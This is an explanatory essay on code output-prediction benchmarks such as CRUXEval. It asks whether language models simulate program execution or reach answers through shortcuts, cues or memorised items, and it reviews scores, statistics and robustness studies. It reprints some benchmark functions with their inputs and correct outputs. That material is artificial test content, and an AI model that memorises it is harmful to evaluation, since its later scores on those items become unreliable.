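# Output-Prediction Benchmarks as Evidence That Language Models Simulate Code Execution

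## What output prediction asks of a model, and what would count as simulating execution

Output prediction is the task of stating what a given program returns on a given input, without running it. Researchers use it to test large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on text and code to continue a text piece by piece. A computer finds the output by executing the program, carrying out one instruction after another and storing each value that changes. Language models often give the right answer too, which raises the question of whether they do something like execution themselves or reach the answer another way.

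*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that much later work builds on, contains 800 short Python functions, each with one input and the output it produces. It tests output prediction and also the reverse task, input prediction, in which the model has to find any input that makes the function return a given output. Gu and colleagues grant that a Python interpreter does output prediction perfectly, but they hold that a good code model should understand execution about as well as a strong programmer. A programmer hunting for a bug has to work out in her head what a piece of code does with a particular value, and a model that repairs code presumably needs some version of the same skill.

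### One program, step by step

One example in the CRUXEval paper, its Listing 2, is short enough to follow by hand. The function receives a list, which it calls `nums`, and stores the list's length under the name `count`. Then comes a loop of two lines:

```
for i in range(-count+1, 0):
    nums.append(nums[i])
```

Each iteration of the loop copies the item at index `i` to the end of the list. After the last iteration, the function returns the list.

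In Python a negative index counts from the end of a list, so `nums[-1]` is the last item and `nums[-4]` the fourth from last. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], `count` is 5 and `i` runs through −4, −3, −2 and −1. The loop appends to the same list it reads from, so after each append a given negative index refers to the item one place further right.

| i | Item read | List after the append |
|---|---|---|
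| −4 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] |
| −3 | 3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| −2 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] |
| −1 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |

The last row is the true output. The program state consists of the values of all variables at one moment of the run and the current position in the code. For example, after the iteration for i = −3, `count` is 5, `nums` holds seven items, and the run is about to return to the top of the loop. The execution trace is the sequence of states from start to finish, and the trace length is its number of steps.

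Studies differ in what they count as a step. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) count decisions. A loop containing one `if` with two conditions adds three decisions per iteration, and Listing 2 has four in total. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) count the interpreter's low-level instructions for Python programs, which gives far larger numbers for the same run.

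GPT-4, then the strongest model on the benchmark, answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. Treating the list as unchanging gives this answer, because the loop then seems to append the last four items of the original, 6, 1, 3, 1, in order. But at least two procedures could produce it. GPT-4 may have worked through the loop round by round, correctly except that it kept reading from the original list. Or it may have skipped the loop and copied the end of the list because code that looks like this often duplicates things. Gu and colleagues print the answer without any reasoning text, and the answer alone is consistent with both procedures.

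### How much a transformer can compute before it answers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and passes each one through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the token's hidden state, a vector of numbers, using information from the tokens before it. The model then uses the vector from the final layer to pick the next token. The number of layers is the same whether the loop in the prompt runs four times or four thousand times. Each layer can perform many operations in parallel, but the fixed number of layers limits how many can be performed in sequence.

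The model gets more serial computation by writing tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in a standard transformer information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To get a result from a late layer to an early one, the model has to put it into a token, which the first layer then processes.

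A direct answer, which the model gives at once, is therefore different evidence from an answer that follows a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write first. A correct direct answer must have been produced inside the stack. When the model reasons in writing first, the text may contain every program state, and the stack need only have carried the run from one written line to the next. That is a real ability, but it is little evidence of how long a run the model could follow in its hidden states. The models that Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested scored 33 to 55 percentage points higher with reasoning switched on than with it off.

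The two conditions are not fully separate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model in that study, "off" meant the provider's minimal reasoning level, which may still include some reasoning. Writing the answer can also serve as a chain of thought. Listing 2 returns a list that records every append in order, so a model that writes the list item by item can use the items it has already written, and its "direct" answer is close to a written trace. If the function returned only the sum of the list, 34, the model would not have this help. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using programs whose answer is a single digit.

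Some newer designs are less limited by the fixed number of layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that, across open models, the length of computation a model can do without writing it out closely tracks its number of layers. This computation can be much longer in a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers many times, or in a latent-reasoning model, which feeds hidden states back to the bottom of the stack instead of words. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the makers disclose. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including its latest, Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

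### Routes to a right answer

Internal simulation means the model computes the program's intermediate states in its activations, the numbers its layers compute, and its answer depends on them. On Listing 2, the hidden states at one layer would encode the six-item list, those at a higher layer would encode the seven-item list, and so on. The definition requires dependence because a hidden state can contain information the model does not use. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that a simple classifier can typically extract the right answer several layers before the model's own remaining layers can use it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe the purest version of internal simulation, in which each layer advances the run by one step, so the model can follow about as many steps as it has layers.

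An exact shortcut always gives the right output without computing each state in turn. In Listing 2, round *k* of the loop reads position 2*k* − 1 of the list, counting from zero, whatever numbers the list holds. If the item there was itself appended, applying the rule repeatedly traces it back to an item in the original list. For any five-item input [a, b, c, d, e], the appended items are therefore b, d, b, b. A model that had learned this pattern would predict the right output for every five-item list without representing the intermediate lists of six, seven or eight items.

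Some shortcuts skip instructions and still always give the correct output. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) includes a six-line program that updates several variables, and asks only for the final value of one, `a3`. Three of the lines don't affect `a3`, so a model can ignore them.

Other shortcuts merge steps. For example, if some inputs flip a switch and others leave it alone, its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a transformer can compute in one layer by counting. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces a step-by-step process with depth that grows more slowly than the number of steps, and proves that one exists for every finite-state process. Training can also produce such networks. Li and colleagues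 trained transformers to track objects through a series of reshuffles and found models that merge neighbouring reshuffles into one, then merge the results, and so on. They found no evidence that any model processed the reshuffles one at a time.

It seems fair to credit a model that merges steps correctly with at least as good a grasp of the program as one that works through each step, so "shortcut" need not be a criticism. Still, a model that has learned only the b, d, b, b template has not computed the list's contents after two rounds, and it may be unable to output them.

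Other cues are often right, but not always. For Listing 2, "copy everything but the first item" fails on [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], but it is right on every two-item list and on every longer list in which all items after the first are equal. If the test input had been [2, 6, 6, 6, 6], both of the faulty procedures that could explain GPT-4's answer would have given the correct output. A program's general appearance can also be a cue. When La Malfa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to simulate sorting algorithms on long inputs, it stopped simulating and printed the numbers in order, which they call a "lazy execution regime". This works when the program sorts correctly, but the model would give the same ordered answer, and be wrong, if a bug left the numbers unsorted.

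Recall means reproducing an answer that the model saw in training with the same or nearly the same test item. CRUXEval's functions, inputs and outputs are public, so training data gathered after its release may contain them. To check for recall, *When Names Disappear* (2025) generated new inputs whose correct outputs differ from the published ones, then counted how often a model still returned the published output. It also suggests that variable and function names may work as "access keys" to memorized answers, in which case renaming them should make some of those answers inaccessible.

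In written simulation, the model writes the intermediate states in its chain of thought and uses each one to work out the next. A model asked about Listing 2 would write out something like the rows of the table above and copy the last one into its answer. A model that prints a plausible trace but takes its answer from elsewhere would not count. La Malfa and colleagues noticed that most errors on simple straight-line programs came in responses that gave the result without a trace, and *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for programs with skippable lines.

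A model can combine methods. It might trace two iterations of a loop and guess the rest. Some of the models that Li and colleagues trained used a simple parity check to rule out some of the possible final arrangements, and merged steps to choose among those left.

### What each route predicts

These routes can produce the same answer on a given test item, but their answers should differ when an experimenter changes the input, the names or the trace length.

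| Route | New input, same program | New variable names | Longer trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal simulation | Accuracy holds if the run is no longer | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls, steeply once the steps outrun the layers |
| Exact shortcut | Accuracy holds wherever the formula applies | Accuracy holds | Little or no fall within the lengths seen in training |
| Cue that is often right | Accuracy falls where cue and program disagree | Accuracy falls if the cue lies in the names | No regular fall; what matters is whether the cue still fits |
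| Recall | Accuracy collapses, and old outputs reappear | Accuracy falls if the names trigger the memory | Published items stay easy at any length; new ones fail |
| Written simulation | Accuracy holds if the run is no longer | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls gradually as slips add up, and the text grows |

"Accuracy holds" must be interpreted carefully, because a model can simulate execution and still make mistakes. Suppose a model simulates every run, follows each step correctly 99% of the time, and makes its errors independently. It then gets a 4-step run right 96% of the time but a 100-step run only 37% of the time. Spiess and colleagues introduce a related measure, the share of programs on which a model is right for every one of a set of inputs. They argue that a model that truly understands a program should get all of them right, which is hard to dispute as an ideal. But by the same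 arithmetic, a simulator that is right on 95% of runs would get all of ten inputs right for only about 60% of programs. A low value is therefore weak evidence against simulation, though much stronger evidence that the model shouldn't be relied on.

A fall in accuracy can also have a cause unrelated to any of the routes. A longer run of the same program usually also involves other branches, larger numbers and a longer answer, and Chen, Bucur and colleagues say that their gaps between short and long runs do not isolate trace length or a state-tracking mechanism. Misleading names might make a program harder to read for a model that then simulates it faithfully. The absence of an expected fall can be more informative. La Malfa and colleagues found only a weak link between the complexity of a sorting algorithm and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on it, and took this as a sign that the model was not carrying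 out the procedure.

Some of the table's rows are hard to distinguish by experiment. Internal simulation and an exact shortcut should give the same results on new inputs and new names, so only varying the trace length can separate them. Even that test can be ambiguous, since Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts their transformers learned generalised poorly to sequence lengths absent from training. A drop in accuracy on long runs might then come from a simulator that ran out of layers or from a shortcut applied to lengths outside its training range.

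### From a right answer to a mechanism

The inference from a benchmark score to simulation has a simple form.

1. The model gives the right output.
2. Getting the right output requires computing the program's intermediate states.
3. Therefore the model computed the intermediate states.

The argument is valid, and its first premise, that the model predicts the correct output, is easy to check by running the program. The conclusion then depends on the premise that correct prediction requires simulating execution, which papers mostly assert in passing. *Debugging code world models* (2026), a study of models trained to predict execution traces, says of CRUXEval's output task and a similar one that the model "must simulate execution to produce the correct output". Gu and colleagues, explaining why a chain of thought helps more with outputs than with inputs, write that output prediction "only requires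 executing the program step by step". Perhaps neither sentence was meant as a claim about mechanism. La Malfa and colleagues more cautiously call correct simulation of each step a *sufficient* condition for solving such tasks. A flawless simulator would therefore score 100%, but this leaves open whether a model could reach that score another way.

As a general claim, necessity is false, and Listing 2 is enough to show it, since the b, d, b, b template gets every five-item list right. The reverse task makes the point even more cheaply. The function keeps the original items at the front and adds one fewer than it received, so a nine-item output must come from a five-item input, and the first five numbers are the answer. Nobody has to run the loop. (GPT-4 missed this as well and answered [2, 6, 1].)

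A weaker defense of the inference is that, even if no single item requires simulation, no one formula or cue would cover hundreds of unrelated programs, so a model without a general method would need a separate trick for each. This is a serious argument, and probably what most people have in mind when they read a high score as a sign of simulation. The strength of the conclusion then depends on which other methods the test items rule out, and one can examine this item by item.

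For Listing 2, a correct answer on [2, 6] rules out almost no alternative to simulation, because copying the tail also produces it. A correct answer on [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] rules out tail-copying, but the model could have recalled it, since this example is published. Five new numbers make recall of the whole answer unlikely, but the model could still be using a template for five-item lists. That template fails on a six-item list, for which the appended items are b, d, f, d, d. The general rule about position 2*k* − 1 agrees with the program on every list, so a model that uses this rule and one that simulates the loop will give the same output on any input. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to examine the model's account of the list after two rounds, the text it writes before answering, or its hidden states, rather than just the output.

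## How CRUXEval is built and what its scores show

Researchers gave neural networks this task long before CRUXEval. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to read short programs character by character and write out the result. Austin, Odena and colleagues tried the task again in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), with models that could write simple Python functions. Even the best of those models generally could not predict what a program would return on a given input. Gu and colleagues believed CRUXEval was the first public benchmark for this ability.

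### From 102,000 functions to 800

Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B, Meta's open code model with 34 billion parameters, write CRUXEval's programs. Each request named a built-in Python method, such as `str.zfill`, and asked for a function that uses it and five inputs for that function. The requests covered 69 methods (47 for strings, 11 for dictionaries and 11 for lists). Each request also included two examples from a set of ten that the researchers had written by hand. Listing 2, the loop that appends to its own list, is one of the ten, with the same input. With a single fixed pair of examples, about 60,000 requests yielded only about 5,000 different functions, so the researchers rotated through 25 pairs. They also found that random-looking inputs in the examples made the resulting benchmark considerably harder.

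Code Llama produced 102,000 functions, and running them gave 489,306 input-output pairs. Gu and colleagues filtered these and randomly selected 800 of the remaining functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and with one input. The benchmark can't test the kinds of code that the filters excluded.

| Filter | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| The code has 75 to 300 characters | Long programs and most interaction between functions |
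| No floating-point numbers, true division or exponentials; other integer operations need one operand of 3 or less | Arithmetic |
| String and list operations need one argument of length 3 or less | Operations that combine two long sequences |
| The run ends within two seconds, without an uncaught exception | Heavy computation, infinite loops, crashes |
| No imports, randomness or side effects | Outside libraries, files, user input |

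Gu and colleagues wanted items that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without writing anything down. This makes wrong answers easier to interpret, since a model that fails probably misunderstood the code rather than made an error in a long multiplication.

For the question of simulation, though, the filters have a cost. Internal simulation and an exact shortcut come apart mainly on long runs, and CRUXEval has few of them. Spiess and colleagues traced its functions on the original inputs and on new ones, and by their count about half of the runs involve at most one decision. Many items hardly have a sequence of states at all. One function consists of a single call:

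```
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
```

On the input ('hymi', 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf'), the function returns 'hymi' unchanged, because 'hymi' doesn't begin with the longer string. To predict this, a model has to apply the definition of `removeprefix` and identify which argument comes first, though the parameter names suggest the wrong order. It doesn't have to track anything over time. GPT-4 failed this item in all ten attempts, even with a chain of thought.

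Knowledge of Python's methods seems to matter throughout the benchmark. The hardest items tend to use obscure methods such as `str.maketrans` and `str.rsplit`, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of them. A model that fails such an item may still be able to follow a loop.

### The scores in 2024 and in 2026

The original scores, published in January 2024, are for direct answers. Gu and colleagues report them as pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, which they estimated from 100 answers per item (ten for OpenAI's models). A selection:

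| Model | Parameters | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder Instruct | 33 billion | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| WizardCoder | 34 billion | 41.2% | 42.8% |
| Code Llama | 34 billion | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| Phind v2 | 34 billion | 38.3% | 47.9% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 23.3% | 13.9% |

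No open model got beyond 44% on outputs or 48% on inputs. GPT-4 reached 82% on outputs when it could reason in writing first.

These scores are now out of date. In 2026 Spiess and colleagues reported results on the output task, using the 684 functions for which they could also generate ten new inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.12%, with six wrong answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.10%. Even GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, scored 96.78%. Stronger models have come out since, but CRUXEval can barely rank them because scores are already so close to 100%.

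The scores behind the rise from 63% to 99% are not directly comparable. GPT-4 had to answer directly, whereas Spiess and colleagues ran the newer models on their default settings and don't report whether the models reasoned before answering. They also marked a response as right if any assertion in it was right, so a model could improve its chances by giving several answers. The items had also been public for about two years by then. GPT-5.2 scores about 20 points lower on new inputs to the same functions, while Gemini 3 Pro's score doesn't drop, so 99% may not reflect the same ability in both models.

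### How precise a score is

Another draw of 800 functions from the same process would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is σ/√n, where n is the number of items and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual items. If each item is scored right or wrong, σ is √(p(1 − p)) for a model with accuracy p. This is largest at p = 0.5, where σ is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5/√800, or 1.8 percentage points.

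Gu and colleagues estimated the error at about 1.5 points by bootstrap, repeatedly resampling their own items and measuring how much the score varied. Their figure is lower because they averaged many answers per item. An item that a model gets right 60 times in 100 counts as 0.6, and such fractional scores are less spread out than scores of only 0 or 1. Having the model answer the same items again adds only about 0.2 points of error.

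A margin of two standard errors is then about 3 points either way. Phind v2 scored 47.9% on input prediction and Code Llama 34B scored 46.5%, and Gu and colleagues warn against concluding that Phind is better. Gaps smaller than the margin can still be real when two models answer the same items, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. DeepSeek Coder's 33-billion-parameter base model beat Code Llama 34B on output prediction by only 2.5 points, but it stayed ahead in more than 97.5% of the paired samples. The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%. For a model that scores 99% on 684 items, it is about 0.4 points, still far more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

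The standard error estimates how much a model's score would vary across other samples of the same kind of function. It doesn't measure how the score would change with longer programs or differently worded prompts. A model that reached the same score by recalling its answers would also have the same standard error.

### What a guesser would score

Random guessing scores 25% on average on a multiple-choice test with four options. Output prediction has no such obvious floor, because most functions could return any of a huge number of strings or lists. But some CRUXEval functions have only two possible outputs. One checks whether a text ends with a given suffix, so it returns True or False, and another returns either 'Half Life' or 'Not found'. Gu and colleagues remark that GPT-4 with a chain of thought was consistently wrong on both, while other models sometimes got them right. This is weak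 evidence that those models understood the code better, since random guessing would also sometimes be right. If one item in ten had two possible outputs, guessing on those items alone would add 5 percentage points to a score on average. The statistics published with the benchmark cover program length, step counts and methods, but not the number of possible outputs.

Another simple strategy is to always repeat the first argument. This gives the right answer on the `removeprefix` item, where it does better than GPT-4. It also works whenever a function looks for something, fails to find it and returns its input unchanged.

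Neither Gu and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues compare their models' scores with a guessing baseline, so readers can't tell how much better than guessing a score of 40% is. Such a baseline would not be hard to build. One could score a program that echoes its input or always returns the most common output, or a model that sees the function's first line and the input but not the body.

The closest available evidence on how much guessing helps comes from a side experiment in which Gu and colleagues had different models write the test items. Code Llama 13B predicted 24.3% of outputs correctly on items written by Code Llama 34B and 49.7% on items written by GPT-3.5. After looking through some of the items, the researchers attributed the difference to GPT-3.5's more guessable inputs, such as "abcde" where Code Llama had "mai2!". The functions also differed, and the filter was looser than the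 final one, so guessability may not explain the whole 25-point gap. Still, the gap is larger than the one between Code Llama 34B and GPT-4 on CRUXEval itself. This suggests that random-looking inputs made CRUXEval much harder to pass by guessing, though nobody has measured how much guessing remains.

In input prediction, any input that produces the given output counts as correct, so a problem can have many correct answers. One function takes a number and a text, and returns the text reversed if its length equals the number and False otherwise. Almost any input gives False, but when asked for one that does, GPT-4 answered with 5 and "Hello", which has five letters. Another function repeatedly strips a speaker's name from the front of a text until the text no longer starts with it. One correct answer is to use the wanted output as the text, along with any name that doesn't occur at its start.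 GPT-4 used the wanted output as the text but gave an empty string as the name. Every text starts with the empty string, so the loop would never end.

These examples come from a larger pool that includes functions outside the final 800, but they show why the input and output scores don't measure difficulty on the same scale. So GPT-4's higher score on inputs (67%, against 63% on outputs) isn't evidence that it reasons better backwards than forwards.

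### Two patterns across models

Gu and colleagues found two regularities in the scores that seem to say something about understanding.

Some models that do well on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 tasks in which a model writes a function from a description, do not do as well on CRUXEval. Several groups had improved open models by distillation, training them on text generated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. WizardCoder 34B, for example, started from Code Llama 34B and raised the HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval's output prediction task it scored 41.2%, against 41.1% for Code Llama, and on input prediction it did slightly worse than Code Llama. Phi-1 beat most of the bigger models on HumanEval but came near the bottom on CRUXEval. Gu and colleagues infer that such models may have learned to write code without learning to reason about it.

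This could be right, but it assumes that the gain on HumanEval reflects an equal gain in the ability to write code. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new problems from programming contests and found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but not on the new problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that these models overfit to HumanEval. If so, the distilled models may have improved less at writing code than their HumanEval scores suggested, and their flat CRUXEval scores would not need a separate explanation involving execution.

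More mundane explanations are also possible. Gu and colleagues speculate that the distilled training data contains few of the obscure methods that CRUXEval uses. Answer format may also contribute, because Phind so often wrote an explanation before its answer that it needed a separate prompt.

Models with high output scores also have high input scores. The tasks look quite different, since predicting an output means running the code forwards and predicting an input requires some idea of what the code does overall. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest that the ability to reason about code carries over from one task to the other. But scores on almost any two tests will correlate if larger and better-trained models do better on both. The same pattern would appear if bigger models knew more Python methods or had picked up more cues for each task separately.

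Comparing difficulty function by function is more informative. If a model works out what a function does and uses that to predict both outputs and inputs, functions that are easy on one task should tend to be easy on the other. Gu and colleagues plotted difficulty on the two tasks for all 800 functions and saw "little to no correlation". This is only moderate evidence against a shared understanding of each function, because other things also affect difficulty. A function that returns True or False has an easy output to guess and usually many valid inputs, while one that sorts a long string has an output that is tedious to work out and a trivial input (the sorted string itself).

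But GPT-4's worst failures overlap across the two tasks. With a chain of thought, it failed all ten attempts on 54 output items and on 65 input items. If the two kinds of failure were independent, we would expect them to share 54 × 65 / 800 ≈ 4 functions, but they shared 22. So GPT-4 does seem to fail on some functions whether it is predicting the output or the input. However, Gu and colleagues judged most of the 22 simple, with only two that require simulating several steps. The `removeprefix` function is among the 22. These failures may come from errors about what a Python method does, which would produce wrong answers on both tasks without showing how the model handles a sequence of states.

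### Contest programs and nineteen languages

LiveCodeBench includes an execution task with the same format as CRUXEval's output prediction, built from programs that people submitted as solutions to contest problems on the website LeetCode. Its main novelty is that every problem has a date, so researchers can limit a test to problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. This precaution seems justified, because Jain and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4o, did markedly worse on LeetCode problems newer than their training data. They show this for writing code and for predicting a test's output from the problem statement.

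Across 52 models, those that did well on one of the benchmark's four tasks tended to do well on the others, but the correlation was loose. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, for example, were considerably better at the execution task than at writing code.

Problem dates protect against recall, but a model can still predict a contest program's output without simulating the code. A correct contest program returns the answer to a stated problem, so a model that recognises the problem can solve it another way, much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did with sorting algorithms. LiveCodeBench's test-output task shows that this is feasible, since models must give the output from the problem statement and an input, without seeing a program. CRUXEval mostly prevents this by using arbitrary functions.

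In *CRUXEval-X*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) translated the benchmark into 18 other languages, including C++, Java, Rust and Perl, to find out whether scores depend on Python. They converted the test cases by fixed rules and had language models translate the functions, keeping a translation only if it passed its tests. After repairs and 38 corrections by hand, they had 500 items available in all 19 languages. This selection may favour functions that are easy for language models, because functions that no model could translate dropped out.

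GPT-4o's output score ranged from 70.8% in Racket to 77.6% in JavaScript, with 75.4% in Python. Its input score varied more, from 64.6% in C++ to 75.4% in Go. Its performance therefore isn't tied to Python's syntax, as one would expect of a model that works out the program's behaviour. Even where its averages are similar, though, it may get different items right in different languages. Xu and colleagues give an example in which moving from Python to C++ turns a right answer into a wrong one.

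The small models Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 were trained only on Python, yet they predicted 16% to 26% of outputs correctly in the other languages, in the best cases about as well as in Python. Xu and colleagues call this generalisation across languages. They may be right, since loops look similar in many languages. But a model that guessed by repeating the input would also score about the same in every language, and without a baseline we can't tell how much of the 16% to 26% such guessing could account for.

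On input prediction, Phi-1 scored 23.6% in Perl, which it was never trained on, and 11.8% in Python. The difference more likely comes from the format of its answers, or from Perl accepting inputs that Python would reject, than from a better understanding of Perl.

Translating an item does little to rule out recall by later models, because its input and output stay the same apart from notation. A model that had memorised the pair from the published Python version could reproduce it in any of the 19 languages, so a test meant to rule out recall has to change the input.

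## What happens when inputs, names and comments are changed

A Python interpreter ignores comments and returns the same result whatever a program's variables are named. A model that executes code in some form should therefore give the same answer when only the names or comments change. It should also do about as well on a new input that makes the program run for about as long. Researchers can test this by changing published benchmark items and asking the model again. A fall in accuracy counts against simulation only if the change hasn't also made the item harder or the question less clear.

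### Ten new inputs for every function

Spiess and colleagues tested fourteen models this way on CRUXEval. They made small changes to each function's published input, keeping its type (a list stays a list), and ran the function on each changed input until they had ten new inputs for each of 684 functions.

Separately, they kept the input and changed the code. In one version they replaced every name with a common one from 50 popular Python projects, chosen without regard to what the variable does. In another they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding lines that never run. They also tried a reworded prompt. These are the results for the three proprietary models:

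| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| New inputs | 79.6% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Rewritten code | 76.4% | 95.8% | 87.9% |
| Published items, reworded prompt | 76.2% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| New inputs, reworded prompt | 76.0% | 99.3% | 96.9% |

The rows for renamed and rewritten code come from a separate comparison, in which the unaltered items gave 99.2%, 99.2% and 97.2%.

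The other eleven models, which are open and have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 12% and 67% on the published inputs. On the new inputs they lost only 1.1 percentage points on average, and three improved. So the new inputs are about as hard as the old ones, and GPT-5.2's loss of nearly 20 points must be due to the model rather than the inputs.

For the open models, recall can't account for many of the right answers. But the test doesn't distinguish simulation from shortcuts. The new inputs are small variations on the published one, so a cue that works on the published input will often work on them too. For example, a function that returns its published input unchanged will often return similar inputs unchanged.

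### Where GPT-5.2's 99% comes from

The reworded prompt changes one of the two worked examples in CRUXEval's original prompt and adds two instructions. The model should track the types and values of all variables, and it should answer with the exception (Python's term for a runtime error) if the code raises one. These changes made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5.2 scored 23 points lower on the published items, although their functions, names and inputs were unchanged.

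GPT-5.2 scores 99% when the function, input and prompt are all as published, and 76% to 80% when the researchers change any of them. With the reworded prompt, it does no better on published inputs than on new ones.

Spiess and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 Nano was more robust than the flagship, GPT-5.2. Part of the explanation is that the small model was apparently reasoning before it answered and the flagship wasn't. They called the models with default settings, and according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the default reasoning effort for that model is "none". It generates no hidden reasoning unless the developer asks for it. CRUXEval's prompt also includes an instruction not to output any extra information, so GPT-5.2's scores here are probably close to direct-answer scores. GPT-5 Nano is an older model, and Microsoft's reference page *ReasoningEffort type* gives medium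 effort as the default for all models before GPT-5.1.

On this reading, 76% to 80% is unremarkable for a strong model that answers immediately (GPT-4 scored 63% in 2024), and the 99% is the result that needs explaining.

Recall is an obvious possible explanation. CRUXEval came out in January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* model page gives a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025, so the model's training data could easily have included the benchmark. For recall to explain the result, the data would probably have had to include the exact items, since familiarity with the functions was not enough for Code Llama 34B. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned that model on nearly 140,000 examples, half of them CRUXEval's own functions with other inputs, its accuracy levelled off below 70%.

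But memorisation does not easily explain the result with the reworded prompt. The function and input are unchanged, so a model that had memorised the pair should still benefit under slightly different instructions, yet GPT-5.2 shows no visible benefit. For memorisation to explain this, the model's recall would have to depend on the standard prompt as well, which is possible because that prompt is also public.

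A second group's results show the same thing. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave GPT-5.2 the published CRUXEval items with a different prompt and let it try again after a wrong answer, up to five times. The model got 86.0% of the items right.

Spiess and colleagues propose another explanation. They suspect that GPT-5 Nano is a quantized version of GPT-5, with its weights stored at lower precision. Quantization can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, which could make Nano more robust. This is a guess about how OpenAI built the model, and it doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's steadiness. It also isn't really an alternative to recall, because the data GPT-5.2 fitted too closely would presumably be the published items. The difference in reasoning settings explains Nano's lead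 with fewer assumptions.

A setup error could produce the same pattern. The scores would look much like these if the calls on the published items had run with reasoning on and all the others with it off. Nothing in the paper points to this, but Gemini 3 Pro also scores 99%, and it is suspicious that GPT-5.2's high score disappears when the instructions change. Two checks would help. One is to rerun both prompts with the reasoning setting fixed. The other is to count how often GPT-5.2 answers a new input with the published output, which is how *When Names Disappear* tested for recall. Until then, the 99% is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.2 predicts the output of a program it hasn't seen.

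### Errors that cluster by program

Spiess and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of functions for which a model is right on every input. GPT-5.2 reaches 56%, which they take as a sign that it is much less reliable than one would expect from its 99% score. That's fair, but 56% is also surprisingly high for a model with 79.6% accuracy on new inputs. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten new inputs right for only about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰).

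| Model | Accuracy on new inputs | All right, if errors were independent | All right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 94% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6% | 71% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 10% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 7B | 43.3% | below 0.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 41.8% | below 0.1% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 made no errors on about 384 of the 684 functions and was right a little over half the time on the other 300. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the program, and much less on chance slips that could happen anywhere.

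Several things would produce such clusters. A model that simulates execution will make more mistakes on programs that run for longer. A model that misunderstands `rsplit` will fail only on the inputs where the misunderstanding matters, which might explain why GPT-5.2 still gets half the answers right on the programs it does badly on. Guessing can also produce clusters, because a model that always answers False gets a perfect score on a function that returns False for ten similar inputs. The 56% therefore shows that GPT-5.2 has some method that works across a whole set of similar inputs for about half of the programs, but not that it understands those functions. The method can't be recall, because nobody had published these inputs.

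The models in the last two rows of the table are almost equally accurate, but their errors are spread differently across functions. Nemotron 7B, which NVIDIA trained to reason about code, is right on all ten inputs for only 4% of functions, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5 Instruct. This may be because a model that writes out its reasoning can make a mistake on any input, even for a program whose output it usually predicts correctly. Nemotron may also have left some answers unfinished or written them in a form that the scoring script couldn't read.

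### Inputs that crash the program

Some of the altered inputs made a function crash. CRUXEval had filtered out such cases, but Spiess and colleagues kept 834 of them as a separate test, in which the right answer is the exception Python raises. With CRUXEval's original prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 15% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%.

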